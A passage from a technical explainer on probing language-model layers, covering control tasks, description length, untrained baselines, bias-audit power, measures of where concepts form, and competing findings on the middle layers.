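Accuracy is slightly higher on layer 1, but selectivity is higher on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which gives the probe an extra clue to the part of speech. The same can happen in the early layers of a transformer, where a good score for an abstract label may come partly from familiar words.

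Selectivity shows how much of a probe's score memorising could explain, but the probe may rely on memorising less than that. Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is too artificial. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible classifier simply memorises each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for unseen words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a related problem with its own method, which uses a learned prompt in place of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its real score. This made it seem the least selective method, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. A vector that clearly identifies its word also makes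 those labels easier to learn, so selectivity can be low in early layers even if the probe there uses a real abstraction.

A control also has to test for the shortcut the researcher is worried about. Leung retrained the probes on shuffled labels, and selectivity for plain sentiment reached 0.73 at layer 3. Shuffling tests whether a probe can fit noise. The layer 0 score showed that single adjectives were enough to predict the real labels, which shuffling couldn't reveal. A selectivity of 0.73 is also suspiciously high, because it implies the control's accuracy was about 0.27, when shuffled labels should average 0.5. Averaging over many shuffles would give a steadier figure.

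*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the idea to a different shortcut, a vector's position in the reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying a vector from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the vectors at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their scores.

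### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy after very different amounts of learning. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured that difference as the length of a message. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors for a set of texts, but only Alice has the labels. She sends them in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. A label that the probe considered likely takes few bits to send, and a surprising one takes many. With $K$ possible labels, blocks ending at texts $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, and $p_i$ as the probabilities from the probe trained on the first $t_i$ texts, the total length is

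$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

In an invented example, 800 texts each have a yes-or-no label. Encoding the first 100 labels takes 100 bits, however easy the label is to learn. If the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 700 take 106 bits, for a total of 206. With a label that is harder to learn, the probability might be only 0.6 for the next 100 texts and 0.75 for the 200 after that, reaching 0.9 for the last 400. The total is then 318 bits, although both probes end up equally good.

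Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with large nonlinear probes, using the real part-of-speech tags and random control tags:

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Message length, real tags | Message length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

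At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so its accuracy is poor evidence of what ELMo had learned. Message lengths were shorter for the real tags, and a second coding method gave similar figures of 163 kbits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. When Voita and Titov varied the size and depth of the probe, accuracy at layer 0 was higher for the random tags in eight of ten settings, but the message was never shorter for them.

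Description length distinguishes a regular pattern from a memorised list, but a regular pattern can still come from vocabulary alone. If "cave" and "slept" reliably mark texts about animals, a probe will learn that quickly, and the description length will be short even at layer 0. The drop in description length after layer 0 is more useful. For real part-of-speech tags, it falls from 173 kbits at layer 0 to 96 at layer 1, so context makes parts of speech much easier to learn, even though accuracy rises by only 3.8 points.

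### Untrained networks

Some of a layer's advantage over layer 0 can arise without any training of the model, as in Alain and Bengio's digit network. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a probe on a BERT with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews with some success. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people, and a standard analysis linked parts of the brain to the emotions in the pictures.

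A probe can succeed on an untrained model because even random embeddings give each word its own vector, and random layers pass much of that information on. The probe then learns which vectors tend to appear in positive reviews. How well this works depends on the task. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features in three models and got average scores of 0.60 to 0.68 from untrained copies, against 0.76 to 0.84 from the trained models. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a probe for the indirect object of a sentence had an accuracy of 0.928 in Pythia-6.9B before the model was trained. A score of 0.95 on that task would be well above chance but only 0.022 above the untrained model.

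To find out what the trained layers add, the control should keep the trained embeddings and randomise everything above them. Voita and Titov did this with ELMo. For labelling the grammatical relation between two words, accuracy was 80.9% at layer 0, 90.3% with a random layer on top and 94.0% with the trained first layer. About 70% of the trained layer's improvement over layer 0 therefore needed no learned processing, because even a random layer mixes in information from neighbouring words. By contrast, the family-tree probe of Diego-Simón and colleagues scored near zero on an untrained copy of the model.

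### Testing an early probe on later layers

If an early layer already represents a concept and later layers keep it in the same form, a probe trained on the early layer should also work on the later ones. Shou and Guan used this test in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, which studied jealousy in eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They divided jealousy into superiority (another person does better) and relevance (the activity matters to the person who falls short). As a placebo, they also varied the day of the week on which the event happens, which should not affect jealousy.

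For jealousy and for each factor, they wrote 200 pairs of short scenarios. In one pair for superiority, the narrator sings off-key at a talent show, and the next performer either sounds like a professional or forgets the words. Their probe was the average difference between the two versions' last-token vectors, and they scored it by how often it ranked the versions of a new pair correctly.

Accuracy fluctuated in the early layers, rose in the middle layers, and then settled near 100%. For a few factors, it also peaked very early, but probes from those early layers performed poorly on later ones. Shou and Guan suggest that the early peaks came from surface cues such as sentence length. When they modelled jealousy scores as a combination of the factors, superiority and relevance had large weights and the weekday, included as a placebo, had almost none, so the jealousy direction doesn't respond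 to just any difference between scenarios.

The failed transfer is suggestive, but a later layer may hold the same information in a different direction, in which case an early probe would fail there even if it had found the concept. The direction would probably have to change a lot to cause this. When Tsatsos moved probes from base models to their fine-tuned versions, the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, yet AUC on XSTest never fell by more than 0.011. A classifier given only sentence length or word counts would test Shou and Guan's explanation more directly.

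The near-perfect later scores also partly reflect the experiment's design. Each prompt asked the model to rate the factor as high or low, and Shou and Guan kept only the pairs that the model rated correctly. At the last token the model was about to give the right answer, so its late vectors had to separate the two versions. The rise in the middle layers may therefore show where the model works out its answer, which isn't necessarily where it would represent superiority in ordinary reading.

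### When a low score means too little data

The bias probes of Hai and Li scored nearly 1 on contrastive pairs but much lower when few texts named a group, although the models were the same. Their ceiling of $1-(1-\alpha)^2/2$ assumes that the probe separates the marked texts perfectly. The full formula also includes $s$, the distance between the two groups of marked texts, measured in units of the spread within each group:

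$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of texts with a marker, which Hai and Li call purity, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. AUC compares pairs of texts, one from each class. The first term covers pairs in which both texts carry a marker, the second covers pairs in which only one does, and the last covers pairs in which neither does and the probe performs at chance.

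With $s = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, the two values of $\Phi$ are about 1.000 and 0.998:

$$0.09 \times 1.000 + 0.42 \times 0.998 + 0.245 \approx 0.754$$

A separation of 8 is very large. It would give an AUC of 1.000 if every text had a marker, but at most 0.754 when 70% of the texts are unmarked. Hai and Li measured AUCs of 0.67 to 0.73 at this purity, across six models and four categories (gender, race, religion and age). The scores fell short of the ceiling because the probes were trained on only 300 texts. Nonlinear probes usually did worse, as one might expect, since no classifier can beat this ceiling under the formula's assumptions.

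A perfect score on pairs gives little information because, by the same formula, any separation above about 4 gives an AUC of nearly 1. Gender in Qwen2.5-7B had a separation of about 8 and age in GPT-2 XL had one of about 40, but both scored 1.000. When Hai and Li had a language model rephrase the template sentences, separations fell by roughly half or more while most scores stayed close to 1.

A probe can also miss a real signal because the test set is too small. For weak signals, the smallest share of marked texts that an audit can reliably detect is about

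$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma})}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of test texts, $\delta$ is the accepted rate of false alarms and $1-\gamma$ is the power, the probability of detecting a real signal. The two $z$ values are cut-offs from the normal distribution, and they add up to 2.49 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%. With a separation of 1 and 400 test texts, $\alpha^*$ is about 0.26, so the audit will often find nothing unless at least a quarter of the texts carry a marker. Halving that share takes four times as many texts.

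Once markers are very easy to separate, further separation doesn't help, and the limit is the number of marked texts. For 80% power at $s = 8$, Hai and Li's sample-size formula gives about 32 test texts if 30% of texts carry a marker and about 5,300 if only 2% do. Both figures assume the best possible probe. In Hai and Li's simulations, trained probes needed about 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical share of marked texts.

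Below the threshold, we would expect an AUC near 0.5 whether or not the model is biased. Hai and Li therefore recommend reporting such a result as "underpowered", not "unbiased".

The calculation assumes that unmarked texts hold no information about the group, but Hai and Li found that this isn't true of ordinary language. They took 160 sentences that described professions without mentioning gender, and labelled each by whether men or women dominate the profession. A probe trained only on explicit gender markers predicted these labels with AUCs of 0.69 to 0.87. A probe trained directly on the sentences reached 1.000, but this is weaker evidence, because the sentences cover only 16 professions and a probe can memorise them if the same professions appear in both the training and test sets. In natural text, where occupation and gender are correlated, counting explicit markers will understate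 how much information the probe has.

Explicit markers can also produce early peaks. Hai and Li probed every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base for the four categories with 30% of texts marked, and layer 1 or 2 was best in five of the eight model-category pairs. They attribute this to the markers being particular words, which are easiest to detect in early layers. An early peak for "gender bias" in such a dataset may show only that the model distinguishes "he" from "she".

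Comparisons between layers also need enough statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) estimates power for McNemar's test, which uses only the texts on which two probes disagree, and gives 0.8 as the usual minimum. If the two-point gap between layers 16 and 20 in the earlier invented example were real, an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 2,200 test texts. The same calculation applies to a small gap between a probe and its word baseline.

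### Matching score patterns to causes

| Score pattern | Possible causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| High from layer 0 onwards | Single words give the label away, or the probe has memorised them | Keep key words out of both sets at once; if the score holds, test on texts where the words mislead |
| Near 1 at every layer on contrastive pairs | Explicit markers in every text | Test on texts with and without markers, and compare with the purity formula |
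| Rises just after layer 0 | Learned processing, or simple mixing of neighbouring words | Randomise the layers above the trained embeddings |
| Peaks early, dips, then rises again | A surface cue such as length, or a concept that later layers store differently | Train a classifier on length and word counts, then test the early probe on later layers |
| Flat across layers | Memorised words early and an abstraction later, or the same cue throughout | Compare selectivity and description length at each layer |
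| Low early and high later | The model combines words on the way, or the prompt's question makes it compute the label | Compare with layer 0, and probe the same texts without the question |
| High on ordinary test texts but low on new wording | The probe depends on the dataset's vocabulary | See whether a word-count classifier falls by as much |
| Near chance at every layer | The model lacks the property, few texts carry evidence of it, or the test set is too small | Count the marked texts and calculate the detection threshold |

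## How to say where a concept forms

"Sentiment forms at layer 12" could mean that sentiment first becomes readable at layer 12, that it is easiest to read there, or that its readability rises most there. One depth profile can show where each of these happens, usually at three different layers. Measures that need no labels give further results, some of which conflict.

### Peak, onset and gain

The onset layer is the first one whose score clearly exceeds the baselines, and the peak layer is the one with the highest score. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue for a third measure, the gain over the previous layer. If a model works like a pipeline, they reason, a property belongs to the layer where it emerges, however long later layers go on carrying it. If $A_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$, the gain is

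$$g_\ell = A_\ell - A_{\ell-1}$$

An invented model with eight layers shows how the three measures differ:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Gain | | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | –0.01 | –0.05 |

Suppose a score clearly exceeds the baseline when it is at least five percentage points above the score at layer 0. The onset is then at layer 2 (relative depth 0.25), the largest gain is at layer 3 (0.38), and the peak is at layer 6 (0.75). Three researchers with the same data could therefore place the concept near the bottom of the model, somewhat below the middle, or near the top.

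Each measure has a weakness. The onset depends on the margin, and a margin of ten points would move it to layer 3. The peak depends on small differences, since layers 5 to 7 are within two points of each other. The gain subtracts one noisy score from another, and it shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, regardless of what the layer computes.

To compare tasks with different accuracies, Kunz and Kuhlmann divide each positive gain by the sum of all positive gains. In the invented model that sum is 0.29, of which layer 3 contributes 41% and the first three layers together contribute 66%. To account for layers that add some information about the label while losing some, they also train a probe on the combined vectors of a layer and the one before it, then subtract the accuracy of a probe trained on the earlier layer alone. The two versions of the gain gave similar results in their experiments.

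They used seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained on a different language, and two pairs of tasks. In the first pair, the probe tags words that have their most frequent part of speech, or words that don't, such as "love" as a noun if it is usually a verb. In the second pair, it finds the word that a given word depends on (its parent), or the parent's parent. In "The bat slept", the parent of "the" is "bat" and the grandparent is "slept". The best layers, averaged over the seven models, were:

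| Task | Highest accuracy | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Less frequent tag | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.1 |

Measured by accuracy, three of the four tasks fall around the middle of the model, but the largest gains all come in the first few layers. On the tagging tasks, about three quarters of the total gain came in the first three layers. The order of the tagging tasks also reverses between the two measures. A probe can already guess most frequent tags well at layer 0, which leaves little to gain, but less frequent tags need context, which first becomes available in layer 1.

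The models behind these averages differ widely. For less frequent tags, layer 4 was the most accurate in the Finnish model and layer 11 in the German one. Large early gains also don't occur for every label. In Leung's negation data, where single words don't help predict the label, the largest gain comes at layer 4 of 26, and accuracy keeps rising until layer 8.

### A zone instead of a layer

Peak, onset and gain each reduce a gradual process to one layer. James Henry, a security consultant and independent interpretability researcher, proposes describing a range of layers instead. His paper *The Concept Allocation Zone* covers 35 models and seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and credibility, with 250 pairs of contrasting texts per concept.

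Henry doesn't train a probe. He takes the average vector of each class and measures how far apart the averages are, relative to the spread within the classes:

$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B\right)}}$$

Here $\bar{h}_A$ and $\bar{h}_B$ are the class averages at layer $\ell$, and $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is a class's variance summed over all entries of the vector. This separation is quick to compute, but it can be a poor guide to a probe's accuracy. Suppose vectors have 1,600 entries, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the class averages differ only on one entry, by 4. A linear probe that uses this entry gets about 98% of texts right. The separation is only $4/\sqrt{1600} = 0.1$, because the other 1,599 entries add to the spread.

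A concept allocation zone is a segment of the separation curve around one local peak. Neighbouring zones meet at the low point between their peaks, and the outermost zones end at the model's first and last layers. Every layer therefore belongs to some zone, so a zone is not evidence that the model represents the concept there. If separation followed the invented accuracy curve, which has one peak, one zone would cover the whole model. For example, causation in GPT-2 XL has a single zone that spans all 48 layers.

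Zones are more informative than a single best layer when a curve has several peaks. For the order of events in time, Pythia-1.4B has one peak at 17% depth and another at 50%, and a search for the best layer would report only the second. Concepts had 2.20 zones per model on average, but that number depends on how small a bump counts as a peak. When Henry lowered the threshold from 10% of the maximum separation to 0.5%, the total for the seven concepts in GPT-2 XL rose from 7 zones to 10.

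### A direction that turns as the concept forms

Henry also tracks the direction from one class average to the other. If $\hat{d}(\ell)$ is this direction scaled to length 1, its stability from one layer to the next is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

$$DS(\ell) = \hat{d}(\ell) \cdot \hat{d}(\ell-1)$$

A value of 1 means the direction hasn't turned, and 0 means it has turned by 90°. Separation and stability can change independently, since two classes can already be far apart while the direction between them is still turning. Henry found that directions keep rotating within a zone and settle only after its boundary.

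For concepts with two peaks, he compared the directions at the shallow and deep peaks. The average cosine for each concept was between 0.12 and 0.41, or angles of about 83° to 66°. Random directions would have a cosine of about 0.02, so the two directions are related, but a probe trained at one peak might do poorly at the other. A rotation this large could explain why Shou and Guan's early jealousy probes failed on later layers.

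Henry's test didn't support his prediction that the shallow peak reflects vocabulary and the deep one reflects meaning. The directions at both peaks were almost at right angles to the embeddings of related words such as "reliable" and "dubious", with cosines of about 0.02. The test doesn't rule the prediction out, because a layer could depend on individual words without its direction pointing towards their embeddings.

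Henry also predicted that concepts would appear in a similar order in different models, but the result depended heavily on how he defined a concept's location. He measured the agreement with Kendall's $\tau$. When he located each concept at its highest-scoring zone, using a score that combines a zone's height, width and geometry, the median $\tau$ across 29 models was 0.05, or practically no agreement. When he used the zone with the tallest peak instead, with the same models, texts and activations, the median was 0.43.

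### Removing the direction

A peak in separation shows where the classes are far apart, but not whether later layers depend on the difference. *Causally Active, Not Decorative* (Henry, 2026) reports an experiment on 28 models and 17 concepts that removed a concept's direction from the activations and measured how much of the separation disappeared. Removing it at a peak had 3.59 times the effect of removing it just outside the peak, and 606.6 times the effect of removing a random direction.

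Both ratios are weaker evidence than they appear. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the concept's direction, so removing the random direction could have little effect. The comparison with layers outside the peak is partly circular, as Henry acknowledges, because he chose peaks for their high separation, so there is more to remove at those layers.

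Henry also compared removing the direction at the peak with removing it at the layer just after the zone. The intervention worked better at the later layer in 304 of 442 combinations of model and concept (68.8%). For negation in GPT-2 XL, removing the direction at the peak left 59% of the separation, and removing it one layer past the zone left 31%. Henry's first explanation was that the direction has settled by then. But when he controlled for depth in a related comparison of 493 cases, the intervention worked better at the settled layer in only 53.3%, which is not a statistically significant advantage. Intervening deeper seems to help whether or not the direction settles at that layer.

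The advantage also varied by model type, from 73.7% of cases in models with standard attention to 44.1% in Gemma models. Zones with very weak peaks responded almost as strongly as those with prominent peaks, so a peak's height poorly predicts its causal effect on the geometry.

All these tests measure the distance between activations inside the model, and Henry hasn't validated them for changing what a model writes. He works without an institution, and the preprint server arXiv put his intervention study on a moderation hold without giving a reason specific to the paper. He reports that none of the seven predictions he fixed in advance was simply confirmed, and he has retracted several claims from the first version of his framework. His results support treating a concept's location as a range of layers, but the exact boundaries and percentages need independent replication.

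### Measures that need no labels

Peaks, gains and zones all depend on a labelled dataset, and the choice of texts can change the layers where they appear. Some researchers therefore look at the overall shape of the activations on ordinary text.

One such measure is intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a set of data. A thread coiled through a room extends in three dimensions, but you can locate any point on it by its distance along the thread, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. Similarly, a layer's vectors can have thousands of entries but lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions.

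The number of neighbours around a point gives an estimate. If $N(r)$ is the number of other points within distance $r$, the dimension is roughly

$$d \approx \log_2 \frac{N(2r)}{N(r)}$$

If doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours, the data are locally like a line. If the number quadruples, they are like a sheet, and if it grows eightfold, like a solid. In practice, estimators such as GRIDE compare the distances to nearer and farther neighbours.

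In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) applied GRIDE to the last-token vectors that six OPT and Pythia models produced for 10,000 random 20-word texts. They build on Valeriani and colleagues (2023) and on Cheng and a different group (2025), who found that intrinsic dimension rises to a peak in the central layers and then falls. The 2025 study linked this peak in language models to how they build abstract features. According to the 2026 paper, the peak also marks the point where models begin to distinguish sentences that look nearly identical but have different syntactic structures.

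In their own test, they trained linear maps from each layer's vectors to the brain activity of people listening to podcasts. Layers at 40–70% of depth predicted brain activity best, although next-word prediction kept improving up to the last layer. Across the language models, intrinsic dimension correlated strongly with how well a layer predicted brain scans (0.88) and electrode recordings (0.83). Further training on the brain data increased both the intrinsic dimension of the vectors and their semantic content, which makes it less likely that these correlations are a coincidence.

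A high intrinsic dimension doesn't by itself show that a layer represents meaning, because random noise has a high intrinsic dimension too. The measure also gives only one number per layer. It could mark a region where a model builds many abstract features, but it can't show whether sentiment or gender is among them.

Skean and colleagues use a measure from information theory, matrix-based entropy. For one text, they calculate the dot product of every pair of token vectors and put the results in a table. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this table show how much of the total each independent direction accounts for. With $p_i$ as each eigenvalue's share of the sum, the most common version of the entropy is

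$$S_1 = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

Suppose a text has four tokens whose vectors are equally long. If the vectors are all at right angles to each other, each share is 0.25 and the entropy is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If they all point the same way, one share is 1 and the entropy is 0. The exponential of the entropy, $e^{S_1}$, gives an effective number of directions, which is four in the first case and one in the second.

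In decoder-only models, this entropy falls in the middle layers and rises again towards the output. In BERT it changes much less. Skean and colleagues interpret the drop as compression, in which the model keeps the important content of a text and discards low-level noise. They connect it to their finding that intermediate layers outperform the last one on text classification and similar tasks, with the best layer often near the middle.

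Dimension can peak in the middle layers while entropy is lowest there, because the two measurements describe different sets of vectors. Cheng and colleagues measure dimension across the final tokens of thousands of texts, and Skean and colleagues measure entropy across the tokens within one text. Tokens of the same text can become more alike while the texts become easier to tell apart.

Entropy is also sensitive to outliers. Suppose a text has 100 token vectors, all at right angles to each other, and 99 of them have length 1 while one has length 100. The eigenvalues are the squared lengths, so the long vector accounts for about 99% of the total, and the effective number of directions is only 1.1. A low entropy may therefore reflect one unusually long token vector rather than a compact summary of the text.

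### Are the middle layers good or bad at meaning?

Rizwan and colleagues studied the same region and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested each layer on sets of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but means something else. For example, the original could be "In the cave, a bat slept", the paraphrase could be the winged mammal sentence, and the distractor could be "In the game, a bat broke". A layer succeeds if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

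Shared words caused mistakes in layers at every depth. With mean pooling, success often dipped in the middle layers and recovered later, while with the last token it stagnated or improved slowly in those middle layers. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably. Even models trained to compare meanings often failed when the distractor changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

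Part of this could be a weakness of the test. It compares whole vectors, so the strongest differences dominate, while a trained probe can ignore them. Suppose a vector's first two entries depend on wording and the third on meaning:

| Text | Vector |
|---|---|
| Original | (3, 0, 1) |
| Paraphrase | (0, 3, 1) |
| Distractor | (3, 0, –1) |

The original is closer to the distractor (distance 2) than to the paraphrase (distance about 4.2), so this layer fails the comparison. A linear probe that reads the third entry would still classify all three texts correctly.

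That can't be the whole explanation, because Rizwan and colleagues found similar dips when they trained linear classifiers on each layer. Scores for classification, retrieval (finding relevant texts) and sentence similarity fell between roughly 40% and 60% of depth. Token identity was also hardest to read around the middle. They describe this region as a transition in which the model has suppressed the wording but not yet organised the meaning. The region lies at the bottom of the entropy valley and the start of the rise that follows, which is where Skean and colleagues place the strongest representations.

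The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Skean and colleagues | Rizwan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba, BERT and LLM2Vec | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models |
| Tasks | Classification, clustering and reranking | The same three, plus retrieval, sentence similarity and pair classification |
| Best layers | Often around mid-depth | Usually among the last few, but not always the final one |

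Some of the conflict between studies disappears when we check which layers each one compares. The claim that an intermediate layer beats the last one is true whether the best layer is at 50% or 90% of the model's depth. Rizwan and colleagues agree that the final layer is often not the best choice. The studies disagree about whether the layers near 50% are strong or weak.

The choice of tasks explains a little more of the difference between the two studies. Rizwan and colleagues found no dip for clustering, which generally improved with depth, or for reranking, which hardly changed. Clustering and reranking are two of the three task types that Skean and colleagues tested, so averaging across tasks could partly hide a dip. But both studies include classification, where Rizwan and colleagues saw the dip in every model.

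Pooling is a less likely cause, because the middle layers did poorly in the three-text test with both pooling rules. Agarwal also found that two methods of computing a concept's direction from the same texts had average AUCs of 0.737 and 0.591. That gap is about nine times as large as the one between the best pooling rule and the last token. How researchers read the vectors could therefore matter more than which tokens they average.

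The choice of models could also matter, since the two studies share only the Llama 3 family, and in different versions. To settle the question, an experiment would need to use the same models, tasks and classifiers throughout and report the results separately for each task type. Until then, the entropy valley is a poor guide to where a concept forms. One of the embedding models, in which every token can attend to the whole text, had the same dip in performance although its entropy stayed roughly constant, so the dip can occur without an entropy valley.

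### More than one place

Both sides of that dispute look for the layers where meaning is strongest. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, tested whether a model combines words into phrases in any one place. In eight models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, they replaced the separate token vectors of a phrase such as "the old bat" with a single pooled vector at a chosen layer and let the model continue. The tasks included naming the word that fits a definition and finding a synonym.

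If the model had finished combining the phrase by a certain layer, it should need the separate tokens less after that, so pooling them should do serious damage up to that layer and little beyond it. Performance did fall most when the researchers pooled in early and middle layers, but they found no single layer where composition took place, and larger models were more sensitive to pooling. They conclude that models spread composition across many layers and delay combining tokens because training rewards them for predicting every token, not for summarising phrases.

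The intervention is rough, though. Averaged phrase vectors never occur in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input. Averaging could also dilute a meaning that the model had already assembled at the phrase's last token.

Informal experiments on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, give another reason to doubt that a concept forms at a single location. The experiments used very short texts that name two objects or state an analogy. Probes predicted how closely related people judge the objects to be, whether an animal would eat a given food, and whether the analogy is valid. Accuracy peaked around layers 12 to 16, dropped, and peaked again around layers 25 to 33, at relative depths of about 0.15–0.20 and 0.31–0.41. The pattern also appeared in Qwen-2.5-72B, which also has 80 layers, but not in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model or in DeepSeek-V2.5, which is larger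 than either 80-layer model but sends each token through only part of its network.

The peaks were clearest in the outputs of attention and the MLPs, so the model may add the information in two rounds, with the residual stream still carrying some of it in between. When about 100 words of filler followed the short text, information about the two objects was easiest to read from the final token at layers near the second peak. The first round might therefore deal with neighbouring words and the second with the wider context. This is a guess based on a few small datasets, and the analogy test used only fifty analogies. On a curve with two peaks, the onset would belong to the first round, and the peak layer could belong to either.

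### Ready to be put into words

A different approach is to ask when a concept becomes available for the model to talk about. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this in Claude models made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text. They calculate how a small change in the vector at layer $\ell$ would change the final layer's vectors at the same and later positions, and average this effect over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix $J_\ell$, which converts an activation into scores for words:

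$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into token scores, and "norm" is a rescaling step.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 in its head, as instructed. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed each step of the calculation at a different depth, with "arithmetic" first, "nine" in later layers and "seven" in still later ones. In the final layers it showed "edly", the rest of the word being copied.

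Gurnee and colleagues divide the layers into three bands based on what the lens shows across many texts. It shows mostly noise up to about 38% of depth, then abstract content that persists over several tokens until about 92%, and the next token in the last layers. They call the middle band a workspace, after a neuroscience theory about how information becomes consciously accessible.

The boundary at 38% could reflect a limit of the lens, which might miss content that early layers hold. Gurnee and colleagues therefore added a test that doesn't use the lens. They replaced a country's embedding in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. They then measured where the activation lay on the line between the activations that the two unmixed embeddings produce. In the early layers, a 30% share of one country put the activation roughly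 30% of the way towards that country's. From about 38% of depth, the activation stayed close to one country's and switched abruptly to the other's as the mixture changed. This supports a real change near this depth, at least for single-token country names.

A concept can be present in a model without being ready to be put into words. When the model had to continue a story told in the past tense, "past" never appeared in the lens, although the model's next word had the right tense. "Past" did appear when the model was asked when the story took place. The model used tense in both tasks, but the concept became available for naming only when the task required it. Suppressing the strongest lens directions also left sentiment classification almost unchanged, while severely impairing multi-step reasoning. A concept can therefore be readable and useful in layers well before the workspace, or without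 ever entering it.

The three bands seem to exist outside Claude too. In *J-space, open models*, Elie reports similar blocks of layers in open models such as a small Qwen3. An AI agent ran most of those experiments, and Elie says he is not an expert in the field.

### A fixed vocabulary and a moving direction

Henry's rotating directions suggest that models keep changing how they represent a concept. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found much more stability in what individual MLP neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron always adds the same vector, and only the amount depends on the text (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Part 2*). By moving neurons' outputs to other layers, Shone and Dunlap found that such a vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

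Both findings can be true, because a concept's direction is the sum of many vectors. Suppose the "yes" and "no" texts differ by (1, 0) at an early layer. Neurons in later layers respond only to the "yes" texts and add (0, 3) to their representations. The difference is now (1, 3), and the cosine between the old and new directions is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. The direction has turned by 72°, well within the range that Henry found between shallow and deep peaks, even though neither (1, 0) nor (0, 3) has changed its meaning.

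If this happens in real models, the rotation comes from later layers adding new evidence to the old. The early evidence is still in the sum, but a probe trained on the early layer gives no weight to the evidence added later. A probe trained on the later layer uses both, and its accuracy alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

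## Where social groups and stereotypes can be read

A stereotype links a group to a trait, so a representation of a stereotype should depend on both. But many studies of stereotypes train probes on labels that involve only one, such as the user's gender or how friendly a message sounds. Within the same model, probe accuracy can change across layers in very different ways for these labels, and some of them can be predicted from single words.

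### Four kinds of target

| Target | Example | What single words reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A group attribute stated in the text | "I'm a woman" | Nearly everything, unless the text also describes other people |
| A group attribute inferred from indirect cues | A user called Connor, or one who works as a nanny | Often a good guess, because many names and occupations are more common in one group |
| A trait impression of the writer | A message that sounds friendly or incompetent | Part of it, through polite phrases, insults and misspellings |
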